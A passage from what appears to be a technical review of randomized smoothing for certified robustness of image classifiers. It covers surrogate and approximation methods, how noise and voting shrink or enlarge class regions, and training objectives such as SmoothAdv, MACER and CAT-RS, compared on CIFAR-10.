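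This error appears to be very large. For ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks at σ = 0.5, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reports a certified accuracy of 85.4% at radius 0, compared with 8.4% for direct sampling. With 100,000 draws, direct sampling would certify almost every image on which the true label had more than half of the votes. If both figures come from the same network, as the descriptions indicate, then on about 77% of the test images the supposed lower bound on the true label's vote share was above one half, but the actual share was not. The radii reported for those images would then not be valid certificates for the smoothed classifier.

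The likely cause is that noise of length 27.7 takes the copies far beyond the range of a local approximation, as with Bishop's expansion. Direct sampling certifies far more images after noise training, but the scores of Laplace-Bridged Smoothing fell slightly. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to the wider spread of the noise-trained network's scores, which makes their approximation more cautious. The drop is at least as good a sign that the method does not track the actual vote, so its high figures are not evidence that a network can do without noise training.

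### RRISE

In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) keep the noise-trained base classifier and train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the result of the vote from the clean image. They first pass 10,000 noisy copies of each training image through the base classifier and record the vote shares. The surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier, and they train its final part further to output these shares. A single pass through the trained surrogate then gives a predicted label and a predicted share q for that label.

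Because the surrogate can overestimate the share, Park and colleagues measure its errors on a separate set of calibration images. For each one, they sample the real vote, compute a lower bound on the true share of the predicted label, and subtract this from q. They then choose an offset c large enough to cover a set proportion of these differences. For a new image, the program returns the radius

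σΦ⁻¹(q − c)

if q − c is above one half. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, the true share p_A is at least q − c with a probability of at least 1 − β − γ. Here β is the chance of error in the sampled bounds, and γ is the proportion of differences that the offset may leave uncovered. When q − c is a correct lower bound above one half, the surrogate's label must also be the winner of the real vote.

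On four image collections, the surrogate's certified accuracy at radius 0 was within 0.84 percentage points of that obtained by sampling 10,000 noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, it was 70.26%, compared with 70.88% for sampling. Preparing the surrogate takes a lot of computation, so it saves computation overall only after about 50,000 to 100,000 queries. Compared with methods that adapt the number of copies to each image, it took roughly 200,000 queries on CIFAR-10 to save computation.

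Park and colleagues' main results allow a failure rate of 25% for both the surrogate and sampling, instead of the usual 0.1%. The strictest rate they test is 1%. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy hardly depends on the permitted failure rate, so sampling can meet a stricter limit with little loss of accuracy. The surrogate would need an offset that covers nearly all of its errors, including the rare large ones.

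RRISE's guarantee also differs in kind from that of sampling. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* distinguishes pointwise certificates, which hold for each input separately, from certificates that need less computation but have only marginal guarantees, which hold on average over inputs. Sampling gives a pointwise certificate, with at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong radius for any image. RRISE limits the proportion of errors among all test images, and these errors could be concentrated among the images that receive a certificate. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, 27.43% of the test images had a correct label and a positive radius. With errors allowed on 25% of all images, the guarantee would still hold if most of those certificates were wrong. Nothing in the results indicates that this happened, and among borderline images the average radius matched that of sampling to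 two decimal places.

The averaging over inputs is a more serious weakness under attack. A certificate computed at a clean photograph x is a claim that the vote would return the same label at a nearby perturbed image x′. But RRISE replaces the vote at x′ with a single pass through the surrogate, an ordinary network that may have adversarial examples of its own. Park and colleagues note that calibration may fail when the distribution of inputs changes, and an attacker who searches for a misleading x′ changes it deliberately. The surrogate could then return a wrong label together with a positive radius. Sampling at x′ would still give a valid certificate there, because its guarantee does not depend on where the image came from.

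## When a class's region grows and when it shrinks

Every point in the input space gets exactly one label, so noise can enlarge one class's region only by shrinking another's. Which classes gain depends on the shapes of their regions and how densely their examples lie. Voting can move a boundary in the opposite direction from noise-augmented training.

### A disc that disappears

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) prove in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that if a decision region fits inside a ball, voting alone shrinks it when there is enough noise, and eventually removes it as the noise increases.

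The effect is easiest to calculate in two dimensions. Suppose there are two labels, and the base classifier gives label A inside a disc of radius R and label B everywhere else. A noisy copy of the disc's centre stays inside the disc with probability

1 − exp(−R²/(2σ²))

No other point has a larger share of votes for A, so A's region disappears from the smoothed classifier when this probability falls to one half. That happens at

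σ = R/√(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.85R

The region starts to shrink long before that. At a point on the edge of the disc, the tangent line splits the noisy copies evenly. The disc covers only part of the half-plane on its side of the line, so A gets less than half of the votes there at any noise level. For a disc of radius 1, the numbers are:

| Smoothing noise σ | Radius of A's region after voting | Certified radius at the centre |
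|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Mohapatra and colleagues describe a certified radius that first rises with σ and then falls to zero. With exact vote shares, the radius at the centre of this disc only falls as σ grows. It rises first when the shares are estimated by sampling, because the radius certified from 100,000 copies cannot exceed 3.81σ. At σ = 0.10, that limit is 0.38, although the exact shares would give 0.97.

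### More dimensions and more classes

If a class's region is a ball of radius R in d dimensions, the noisy copies of a point at distance s from the centre have a squared distance of about s² + dσ² from it, which varies little between copies when d is large. The vote among these copies therefore shrinks the ball to a radius of roughly √(R² − dσ²), which reaches zero near σ = R/√d. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the typical length of the noise is 13.9, so a ball of radius 20 would shrink to about 14.4, and any ball with a radius below 13.9 would disappear.

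With c classes, a label can win with little more than 1/c of the votes. Mohapatra and colleagues make the most generous assumption, that class 1 keeps every point where it has at least this share. A ball then shrinks once σ exceeds R√c/√(2(d − 1)), and it has vanished by

σ = R√c/√d

The result for balls also covers any region that fits inside a ball. If one region lies inside another before voting, it still does after voting, so as the noise increases, a region vanishes no later than the smallest ball that contains it.

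The formula overstates the noise needed to eliminate the region in high dimensions. With ten classes and d = 3072, it guarantees that the region is gone at σ = 0.057R. But the class's share of votes at the centre already falls to one half at about σ = 0.0180R and to one tenth at about 0.0183R, so the number of classes barely changes the noise needed. A standard certificate requires a share above one half regardless of the number of classes.

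Mohapatra and colleagues also apply the theorem to the ball that encloses all valid images, which has radius √d/2 when inputs lie between 0 and 1. (The paper prints √(d/2), which does not lead to its result.) Any region inside this ball loses all its certificates by σ = 0.71, regardless of the dimension. However, noise-trained networks still certify many CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.00, where practically every noisy copy lies outside the ball. These networks' regions must therefore extend far beyond the valid images, so the theorem's limit does not apply to them.

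### Corners and spikes

Voting also cuts back regions that extend to infinity if they have a narrow end. Suppose that the base classifier returns label A when both of two coordinates are positive, so that A's region is a right-angled corner. At the point (t, t), A wins the vote if

Φ(t/σ)² > 1/2

which requires t > 0.545σ. The tip of the region therefore retreats along the diagonal by 0.77σ, or 0.19 at σ = 0.25.

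Mohapatra and colleagues prove the general version for cones. The tip retreats by a distance proportional to σ, and with two classes this happens to every cone narrower than a half-space. With more classes, their proof requires the angle θ between the cone's axis and its side to satisfy

tan θ < √((d − 1)/(2c ln(c − 1)))

This condition is mild, since it allows angles up to 83.2° for CIFAR-10 and 76.7° for MNIST, and a flat boundary has an angle of 90°. In high dimensions, noisy copies of a point on the axis lie about σ√d away from the axis, so the point must be about σ√d/tan θ behind the tip to keep its label. For a CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 0.25, the tip of even an 80° cone would recede by a distance of about 2.4.

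When a cone-shaped region shrinks, the effect on a nearby photograph depends on whether the cone has the correct label for it. A photograph near the tip of its own class's region may lose its correct label. But if a thin cone with a wrong label ends just short of a photograph of a cat, shrinking the cone moves the wrong label farther from the photograph. A class can therefore lose part of its region while the robust radii of most of its images increase.

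Mohapatra and colleagues say a bounded region has shrunk if its smallest enclosing ball has shrunk, so, as Pal and Sulam point out, the new region need not lie inside the old one. If A's region is a ring with a small hole, for example, voting can fill the hole while moving the outer edge inward. The robust radius would then grow for an image near the hole and shrink for one near the outer edge.

### Unequal accuracy between classes

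To look for such effects in real classifiers, Mohapatra and colleagues measured the accuracy of each CIFAR-10 class separately. They used the same noise level for training and voting. The table gives averages over repeated runs:

| σ | Least accurate class | Most accurate class | ACR | Mean radius, correct images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
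| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 1.50 | 9.8% | 61.2% | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

Accuracy fell especially far for cats, from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1.00, where ships still reached 68%. The average certified radius (ACR) peaks near σ = 0.50, although the difference between 0.50 and 1.00 is within the variation between runs. The mean radius of correctly classified images keeps rising with σ because it excludes a growing number of failures. Dividing the ACR by this mean gives the share of images classified correctly, which is about 64% at σ = 0.50 and 18% at σ = 3.00.

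The growing accuracy gap between classes is well documented, but these accuracies do not show where the boundaries moved. Noise also hides the details that distinguish similar animals, so accuracy would probably fall more for cats than for ships even if compact regions did not shrink.

To separate the effect of voting from that of training, the researchers also smoothed networks trained without noise. On CIFAR-10, such a network's accuracy ranged from 78% to 96% across the ten classes before smoothing. At σ = 0.25, at least eight classes had 0% accuracy, and the best class reached 72%. At σ = 0.50, at least eight classes were again at 0%, while one was at 98%. On ImageNet, the median class's accuracy fell from 78% to 52% at σ = 0.12, 10% at 0.25 and 0% at 0.50.

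On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50, a single label must have won nearly all the votes. This would happen if the other classes had compact regions around their photographs and one label filled most of the remaining space. But after ordinary training, which label fills that space may be largely accidental. The experiment supports the idea that voting favours whichever label fills the surrounding space, but it doesn't show that the photographs of that class are more spread out.

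Noise-augmented training removes much of the difference in accuracy between classes. On CIFAR-10, it narrowed the range of class accuracies from 0–100% to 67–94% at σ = 0.12, but a gap of about 50 percentage points remained at σ = 1.00.

Mohapatra and colleagues also tested whether the disparity arises because training uses a single noisy copy of an image per step. The table shows the gap between the most and the least accurate class, in percentage points, when they used more copies:

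| σ | 1 copy | 10 copies | 25 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 27 | 20 | 18 | 29 |
| 0.25 | 35 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| 0.50 | 38 | 33 | 29 | 87 |
| 1.00 | 51 | 46 | 45 | 61 |

Using 10 or 25 copies narrowed the gap somewhat, but with 50 copies it widened again, so using a single copy explains at most part of the gap. The results with 50 copies are harder to interpret because one class had 0% accuracy at σ = 0.50, which may mean that training went wrong.

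### How training noise can enlarge a compact class

Mohapatra and colleagues argue that noise-augmented training counteracts the shrinkage by expanding compact classes. If every class has the same number of examples, those of a compact class lie closer together, so more of them are near its boundary. Many of the noisy copies just outside the class's original region then carry its label. At high noise levels, the class can expand too much.

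A version of their synthetic data set with simple numbers illustrates this. Each input is a single number. Class A makes up half of the data and lies entirely at 0. Class B makes up the other half, with 40% of all the data at −0.1 and 10% at 0.9. Without noise, a classifier can label all three points correctly.

After training with noise, the best label at −0.1 depends on how many noisy copies of each class land there. With negligible help from the far group, B has a density proportional to 0.4. A's density is proportional to

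0.5 × exp(−0.1²/(2σ²))

which exceeds 0.4 once σ is above 0.15. The network then gives label A at −0.1, where all the clean examples belong to B. At σ = 0.25, A's region runs from about −0.19 to 0.54. Voting at the same noise level does not correct the mistake, since A still gets 63% of the votes at −0.1. A ends up with an accuracy of 100% and B with 20%.

In the earlier example with two points, one class's region grew because that class was more common overall. Here the classes are equally common, but A is more common where they meet, because a fifth of B's examples lie elsewhere. For data sets of this kind, Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the central class's region eventually grows in proportion to σ² if the distant group is far enough away. In this example, the distant group must be more than four times as far from A as the nearer group, and it is nine times as far.

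The researchers recommend avoiding very large noise levels and adapting the training noise to the geometry of the data. The second is hard to do for photographs because nobody knows the shapes of the classes in 3,072 dimensions.

### Separate pieces of the same class

Pal and Sulam start from a different question: for a given level of smoothing noise, does training noise make the vote more accurate on unperturbed inputs? With training noise α and smoothing noise β, they define the excess risk as

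Δ(α, β) = error of the smoothed classifier − error of the best classifier without noise

Training noise helps if Δ(α, β) is smaller than Δ(0, β) for some positive α. Whether such an α exists depends on the interference distance, which measures how far apart the pieces of a class's region are.

Pal and Sulam's first theorem describes a case in which training noise only does harm. The pieces of class A are balls, and the noise is uniform within a distance α during training and β during voting. If the gaps between the balls are wider than both α and β, noise never carries an input from one ball to another, so each ball can be treated separately. Training shrinks it because noisy copies of inputs from outside land near its edge, and voting shrinks it further. The excess risk is therefore lowest at α = 0. Pal and Sulam extend the result to networks that only approximate the best classifier for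 the noisy data, provided the gaps are more than twice the distance the noise can reach.

They also derive an upper bound on the excess risk for regions of any shape. The bound is calculated as if noise removed a layer from each region's edge, at least as thick as the median length of the training noise plus that of the smoothing noise. The bound rises with α, which suggests that training noise could be harmful in general. For images, though, the bound is uninformative. At α = β = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the layer would be about 27.7 thick, while the largest ball that fits inside the space of valid images has a radius of 0.5, so the bound only limits the excess risk to 100%.

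When the pieces of a class lie close together, training noise can join them. In a one-dimensional example by Pal and Sulam, the inputs are spread evenly from −0.25 to 0.25. Inputs between −0.02 and 0.02 belong to class B and the rest to class A, so a gap of 0.04 separates A's two pieces. The smoothing noise is uniform over an interval 0.93 wide.

Without training noise, the base classifier labels every input correctly and gives label B to all points outside the range of the data. A's two pieces have a total length of 0.46, slightly less than half of 0.93. B therefore wins every vote, and the smoothed classifier mislabels 92% of the inputs.

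If we now add training noise that is uniform over an interval 0.10 wide, B occupies at most 0.04 of the interval around any point in the gap, and A occupies the rest. The trained classifier therefore gives label A throughout the gap. A's region becomes a single piece of length 0.50, and A gets at least half of the votes at every input. The error falls to 8%, all from inputs in the former gap. The training noise could not have completely filled a gap wider than 0.05.

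The large improvement depends on very precise choices, because A is just short of a majority without training noise and just reaches one with it. Pal and Sulam also ran a less finely tuned simulation, with randomly placed discs of radius 10 in a square 100 wide. Training noise never helped when the discs were at least 3 apart, but it tended to help when they were closer together and the smoothing noise was strong enough.

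In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training with some noise always improved the vote. The researchers take this as a sign that real classes have small interference distances, but they did not measure these distances and say there is still no efficient way to do so. A simpler explanation is that a network trained without noise has never seen images as noisy as those it votes on. Such a network is not the ideal classifier that the theory assumes at α = 0, so training noise could help even if the pieces of each class were far apart.

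### Why the two papers disagree

Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that training with noise expands compact classes, whereas Pal and Sulam prove that it shrinks isolated pieces. The results differ because the two groups make different assumptions about the density of the inputs.

Pal and Sulam weight each clean input that could have produced a noisy input only by how likely the noise is to have produced it, which is correct only where clean inputs are equally dense. Mohapatra and colleagues account for the density in their synthetic example, and their argument about balanced classes depends on doing so.

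Suppose that class A fills a disc of radius 1, class B surrounds it, and both training noise and smoothing noise have σ = 0.50. If the inputs are equally dense inside and outside the disc, the boundary after training lies where half of a noisy input's possible origins, weighted by the noise, are in the disc. If the inputs are four times as dense inside, the boundary lies where only a fifth are.

| Density inside the disc | Radius of A's region after noise training | After noise training and voting |
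|---|---|---|
| Same as outside | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Four times as high | 1.31 | 1.21 |

Voting without noise training would give a radius of 0.86 in both cases. Training noise adds to this shrinkage when the densities are equal but more than offsets it when the disc is denser, so that A's region extends into B's.

Both results are therefore possible, but classes in a balanced data set are unlikely to have equal density. If two classes have the same number of images and one occupies a much smaller volume, its images must be denser on average. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in its ten classes, so a compact class would be more likely to expand during noise training than to shrink. A small, isolated piece of a class may still shrink if it contains few images. Neither paper measures these densities for photographs. Researchers could test this directly by removing part of one class from the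 training set and checking whether noise training moves the class's boundaries inward more than ordinary training on the same reduced set does.

The same point affects the one-dimensional example with the gap, where Pal and Sulam count the empty space beyond the data as class B, although no training input lies there. If the calculation included the density, the noisy copies just beyond the ends would all come from A, so A's region would extend outward by 0.05 on each side. Training noise would then help more than their calculation indicates.

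### Should training noise match smoothing noise?

Cohen and colleagues got their best certified accuracy with matched noise levels, while Pal and Sulam found that unequal levels could be better for clean accuracy. These findings are compatible because an input counts as correct on the clean test if its true label gets a bare majority of the votes, whereas a large certified radius requires a large majority.

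The example with three groups of inputs shows the conflict. Suppose that the smoothing noise stays at 0.25 and only the training noise changes:

| Training noise | Clean accuracy of the vote | Certified accuracy at radius 0.1 | Noisy copies labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 10% | 61.0% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 60% | 61.9% |

With the lower training noise, the vote is right about all three groups, but its majorities for the two neighbouring groups are so small that their certified radii are only about 0.05 and 0.04. With matched noise, the vote gets the smaller of these two groups wrong, but the larger one has a radius of 0.18. The classifier trained with matched noise also labels slightly more noisy copies correctly, because it is the best classifier for noisy data at σ = 0.25.

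Matching the levels is therefore a sensible starting point when the goal is a large certified radius, and a lower level of training noise is worth trying when accuracy on unperturbed inputs matters more. The training noise can't be too low, though, because real networks also have to learn what noisy images look like. This may be why too little training noise seemed more harmful than too much in Cohen and colleagues' tests.

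The best level of training noise in any one experiment is uncertain. Pal and Sulam used 4,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with 200 noisy copies of each, and trained a new network for each level, so small differences between neighbouring levels could be due to chance. But they cite three earlier papers, including the one by Zhai and colleagues, in which unequal levels also performed better.

Pal and Sulam suggest that their findings may help explain why some researchers choose the smoothing noise separately for each input. This could suit data in which some classes are compact and others spread out. But the formula for the guarantee, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), assumes that an image and its perturbed version get the same level of smoothing noise. If the level depends on the input, an attacker's perturbation may change it, so the guarantee needs a further proof that accounts for this.

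## Training objectives that aim at the certified radius

Plain noise training, which uses only the cross-entropy loss on noisy copies of each image, reduces the share of copies that a network mislabels. The certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) grows faster as p_A, the share labelled correctly, approaches 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the radius by a third, from 2.33σ to 3.09σ, but mislabelled copies are so rare in this range that the network has little to learn from. Over 150 passes through the training set, with one noisy copy per pass, an image with a p_A of 0.99 produces one or two mislabelled copies, and an image with a p_A of 0.999 most likely produces none.

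Five training objectives published between 2019 and 2022 are designed to increase the certified radius more directly than plain noise training does. They leave the certification procedure unchanged, so their guarantees are just as sound.

### SmoothAdv: attacking the vote during training

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, apply adversarial training to the smoothed classifier instead of the base network. A vote count has no useful gradient, so their attack, SmoothAdv, lowers the average probability that the network assigns to the true label. If F_y(z) is that probability at a point z, the attack looks for the x′ within a distance ε of x that maximises

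−ln E[F_y(x′ + δ)]

The program estimates the average from m noisy copies and takes T steps of PGD to find an adversarial image. It then adds the same m noise vectors to that image and trains the network to give the resulting copies the true label.

SmoothAdv takes the logarithm after averaging over the noisy copies, and this order affects which point the attack chooses. Suppose the attack can choose between two points. At the first, the network assigns 0.9 to the true label on 90% of the noisy copies and 0.001 on the rest. At the second, it assigns 0.5 on every copy. The average of the negative logarithms is 0.79 at the first point and 0.69 at the second, so an attack that maximises this average would choose the first, where the true label still wins about 90% of the votes. The SmoothAdv objective is 0.21 at the first point and 0.69 at the second, so an attack that maximises it would choose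 the second, where the vote is nearly tied. Cohen and colleagues had tried maximising the average of the negative logarithms and found it ineffective.

Training on the attacked images raises the true label's vote share at points some distance from the original image, which usually requires a large share at the original too. If the boundary is flat and σ is 0.5, the true label keeps its majority at a distance of 1.0 only if its share at the original is at least 0.977. Salman and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training of the base network gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than this method at all radii.

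They compared their best CIFAR-10 model at each radius with the best of Cohen and colleagues' models. Certified accuracy rose from 61% to 73% at radius 0.25, from 43% to 58% at 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at 1.0. They chose from a much larger set of models, which gives them some advantage, but hardly enough to explain gains of 12 to 16 points. Their certified accuracy was also higher than the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' models under the SmoothAdv attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, apart from abstentions, so the new training must have made the smoothed classifiers more robust, not just easier to certify.

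The attack makes training slow. With ten steps and eight noisy copies, every training image needs 80 gradient computations for the attack and eight for the update, whereas plain noise training needs one. Zhai and colleagues found that training a SmoothAdv model at σ = 0.25 took 82.9 hours, compared with 1.3 hours for plain noise training on the same machine.

### MACER: putting the radius into the loss

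The name MACER stands for "maximising the certified radius". For each image, the program averages the network's probabilities over k noisy copies. Let z_y be the average for the true label and z_r the highest average for any other label. The loss is

−ln z_y + (λσ/2) · max(γ − ξ, 0), with ξ = Φ⁻¹(z_y) − Φ⁻¹(z_r)

σξ/2 is the formula for the certified radius, with average probabilities in place of vote shares. The second term therefore increases the radius until it reaches σγ/2, and λ sets the term's weight relative to accuracy. The term applies only if z_y is the highest average, so an image that the vote misclassifies contributes only through the first term.

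Zhai and colleagues need the cut-off at γ because the slope of Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as its argument approaches 1. The slope is 2.5 at a share of 0.5, 37.5 at 0.99 and about 300 at 0.999, so without a cut-off a few very easy images could dominate the gradient. They use γ = 8, which stops the term at a radius of 4σ, just above the standard procedure's maximum certifiable radius of 3.8σ.

The program multiplies the network's scores by 16 before it computes the probabilities in the radius term, so that the average probabilities resemble votes. An output of 0.55 to 0.45 between two labels then becomes 0.96 to 0.04, which is close to a full vote for the first label.

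MACER does not need an attack, but it uses 16 noisy copies of each image. Each pass through the training set took 16 times as long as in plain noise training. The researchers also trained for 440 passes instead of 150, which took a total of 61.6 hours at σ = 0.25. With 150 passes, MACER performed about as well as SmoothAdv in a quarter of the time.

### Consistency regularisation: making noisy copies agree

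Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, start from the observation that a network which gives the same output for every noisy copy of an image has the largest possible vote share there. They add a penalty for disagreement to the loss of plain noise training:

E[ CE(F(x + δ), y) + λ · CE(F(x + δ), F̄(x)) ]

Here F(x + δ) is the network's list of probabilities for one noisy copy, F̄(x) is the mean of these lists over the noise, and CE is the cross-entropy of its first argument measured against its second.

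The penalty is smallest when the network's predictions on the noisy copies agree and are confident. With two copies and two labels, if the network gives the true label a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.5 on the other, the penalty before multiplication by λ is 0.73. It falls to 0.61 if the probability is 0.7 on both copies, and to 0.06 if it is 0.99 on both.

The penalty would also be 0.06 if both copies got 0.01, because it does not depend on the true label. It moves vote shares towards 1 for some images and towards 0 for others, and only the ordinary loss favours the right label. When Jeong and Shin raised λ to 40 in a test on handwritten digits, the classifier often returned the largest certifiable radius for every input while its accuracy fell to chance level.

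An earlier method, stability training, compares the prediction for a noisy copy with the prediction for the clean image. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it had an ACR of 0.521, slightly below the 0.525 of plain noise training. Jeong and Shin think this is because the network also has to perform well on clean images, although only the noisy ones count in the vote.

The consistency penalty needs only two noisy copies of each image, so training with it takes about twice as long as plain noise training. On one graphics card at σ = 0.5, training took 4.6 hours with plain noise, 8.7 with the consistency penalty, 14.1 with MACER and 23.1 with SmoothAdv. MACER also needed about three times as much memory as the others. SmoothAdv took five times as long as plain noise training in these measurements but 63 times as long in those by Zhai and colleagues, probably because the two groups used different settings.

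### SmoothMix: lowering confidence between an image and its rivals

A wrong label that receives a large share of the votes near an image has its own certified radius, which limits how far the image's region can extend. In *SmoothMix*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) measured these vote shares for a CIFAR-10 model at σ = 0.5. The true label received 66.4% of the votes on average at the test images. When an attack moved the images by up to 5.0, the true label's share fell to 10.7%, and the strongest wrong label received 82.0%. Many of these distant images no longer clearly showed any class, so there was little justification for such high confidence.

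SmoothMix runs a SmoothAdv-style attack without a limit on the distance. At σ = 0.5 it takes four steps of length 1.0. The program then mixes the original image x with the result x̃:

x_mix = (1 − λ)x + λx̃

y_mix = (1 − λ)F̄(x) + λ/C

C is the number of labels, and λ is a random number between 0 and ½. The target y_mix moves gradually from the network's average prediction at x towards equal probabilities for all labels. If F̄(x) assigns 0.9 to the true label and there are ten labels, the target for the true label halfway to x̃ is 0.50. This pushes the boundary away from x without requiring the true label at x̃, where the image may really have changed class. The total loss is the plain noise loss plus η times the cross-entropy on noisy copies of the mixed image, with η = 5 for CIFAR-10.

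SmoothMix can optionally train on the image after the first attack step instead of x. At σ = 0.5, this raised ACR from 0.715 to 0.737 but lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 65.0% to 61.8%. With two noisy copies per image, the attack and the two losses require about 12 gradient computations per image, so by this rough count SmoothMix should need less computation than MACER, which uses 16 noisy copies per image.

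### CAT-RS: treating easy and hard images differently

The objectives described so far use one formula for all images, apart from MACER's condition that the vote be right. Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, argue that this wastes effort on both hard and easy images. Some noisy copies of a hard image may have lost the details that identify it, and the network could only label them correctly by memorising the noise. For an easy image, harmful noise is so rare that random draws seldom include any.

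Their method, CAT-RS, draws M noisy copies and finds the share p̂ that the network labels correctly. It then draws a random number K from the binomial distribution with M trials and success probability p̂, and uses the loss

L_low + λ · L_high, with L_high included only if K = M

L_low is the sum of the K smallest cross-entropy losses among the M copies, divided by M, so it usually leaves out the copies of hard images with the largest losses. If K is zero, the program still uses the copy with the smallest loss, because the network may not have learned the image yet.

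L_high is a worst-case loss. Starting from each of the M noise vectors, the program searches within a small distance for noise that moves the network's prediction furthest from a target, and keeps the worst result. The target is the averaged prediction of a second network trained beforehand with plain noise. Unlike SmoothAdv, which changes the image and keeps the noise fixed, CAT-RS changes the noise.

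With M = 4, an image on which all four copies are right always gets the worst-case loss. If three are right, it gets this loss 32% of the time, and if two are right, 6%. An image with no correct copy contributes only a quarter of its smallest loss. CAT-RS therefore puts less weight on hard images to lengthen the radii of easy ones. It needs considerably more computation than plain noise training because it runs a search from every noise vector and uses a second network.

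### Reported results at σ = 0.5

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at four radii. All rows use a 110-layer residual network and the same noise level in training and voting.

| Training | Measured by | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise, one copy | Jeong and Shin | 0.525 | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% |
| Plain noise, four copies | Sun and colleagues | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
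| SmoothAdv, best settings | Jeong and Shin | 0.717 | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 29.1% |
| MACER, 500 test images | Zhai and colleagues | 0.726 | 66% | 53% | 38% | 19% |
| MACER, all test images | Jeong and Shin | 0.691 | 64.2% | 49.9% | 34.8% | 20.2% |
| Consistency, λ = 20 | Jeong and Shin | 0.737 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% |
| SmoothMix, with first attack step | Jeong and colleagues | 0.737 | 61.8% | 49.5% | 37.2% | 25.7% |
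| CAT-RS | Sun and colleagues | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |

Differences in set-up explain part of the spread. Jeong and Shin traced MACER's higher original figures to its code's default of testing on 500 consecutive images. MACER's gain in ACR over plain noise training also depends on how the baseline is trained. The gain is 0.235 in MACER's own paper, 0.166 in Jeong and Shin's comparison, and only 0.118 in the comparison by Sun and colleagues, who gave plain noise training four noisy copies per image and measured an ACR of 0.680 for MACER.

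The SmoothAdv row shows the model with the highest ACR among hundreds that its developers released. Jeong and Shin measured an ACR of 0.689 for SmoothAdv with fixed settings, but 64.4% accuracy at radius 0. The consistency row also depends on its settings. Lowering λ from 20 to 10 reduced ACR by only 0.012 and raised accuracy at radius 0 by 5.8 points. Differences of one or two hundredths in ACR between these methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

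### How ACR rewards the loss of hard images

The slope of Φ⁻¹ that forced MACER to use a cut-off also affects the metric. Suppose we have an easy image and a hard one at σ = 0.5, all votes not cast for the true label go to a single rival, and we know the vote shares exactly.

| | Share and radius, easy image | Share and radius, hard image | ACR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.99, radius 1.16 | 0.60, radius 0.13 | 0.64 | 100% |
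| After | 0.999, radius 1.55 | 0.40, radius 0 | 0.77 | 50% |

The correct class's share of the votes rises by less than one percentage point on the easy image and falls by twenty on the hard one. ACR still rises by 20%, even though the classifier now gets the hard image wrong. Once the correct class has lost its majority on that image, reducing its share further does not lower ACR.

Sun and colleagues consider the extreme case of a classifier that gives every input the same label. They prove that its ACR can exceed any value if the certification program draws enough noisy copies of each input. On CIFAR-10 the result matters little in practice, because only a tenth of the images have that label. With the usual 100,000 copies at σ = 0.5, the constant classifier would have an ACR of about 0.19. It would need more than 10²⁶ copies per image to match the 0.525 of plain noise training.

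The problem can arise in practice when two classes are equally common. Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier with one that gives the correct class a vote share of 0.9 on every image, at σ = 1. With 50 noisy copies of each image, the constant classifier has the higher ACR, 0.565 to 0.544. With 100 copies its ACR is lower, 0.750 to 0.756, and with 200 it is higher again, 0.913 to 0.909. It stays higher beyond 200 copies, and at 100,000 it is about 1.9, compared with 1.3 for the classifier that gets every image right. The ranking of two classifiers can thus depend on how many copies the tester draws.

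Part of the criticism depends on the certificate, since images without a majority count as zero only because the usual procedure does not use the runner-up's actual share. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the formula with both shares gives better estimates, especially at high noise levels, where the votes spread over more labels. A procedure that bounds both shares would therefore count some of these hard images in ACR, but the steep slope near 1 would remain.

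### Evidence from trained networks

None of the five objectives uses ACR itself as a loss, so Sun and colleagues checked whether the networks trained with them share its bias. They compared the vote shares of all CIFAR-10 test images after each kind of training. The newer objectives produced more images with shares close to 1 than plain noise training did, but also more with shares close to 0. Plain noise training had the most images above any threshold between 0.5 and about 0.65. At σ = 0.5, a share of 0.65 corresponds to a radius of 0.19, so plain noise training has the advantage only at very short radii.

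The researchers also used the length of the loss gradient to measure how strongly easy images (those whose share is above one half) and hard images affect the network's parameters. The average gradient length for easy images was 0.45 times that for hard ones under plain noise training, 0.78 times with the consistency penalty, about equal with SmoothAdv and SmoothMix, and 4.28 times with CAT-RS. The ratio is high for CAT-RS because its loss drops the most difficult copies of hard images. But the ratio does not fully explain high ACR, since the consistency penalty has a lower ratio than SmoothAdv and a higher ACR in the same comparison (0.72 versus 0.68).

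A more direct test was to build the bias in on purpose. Sun and colleagues changed plain noise training in three ways:

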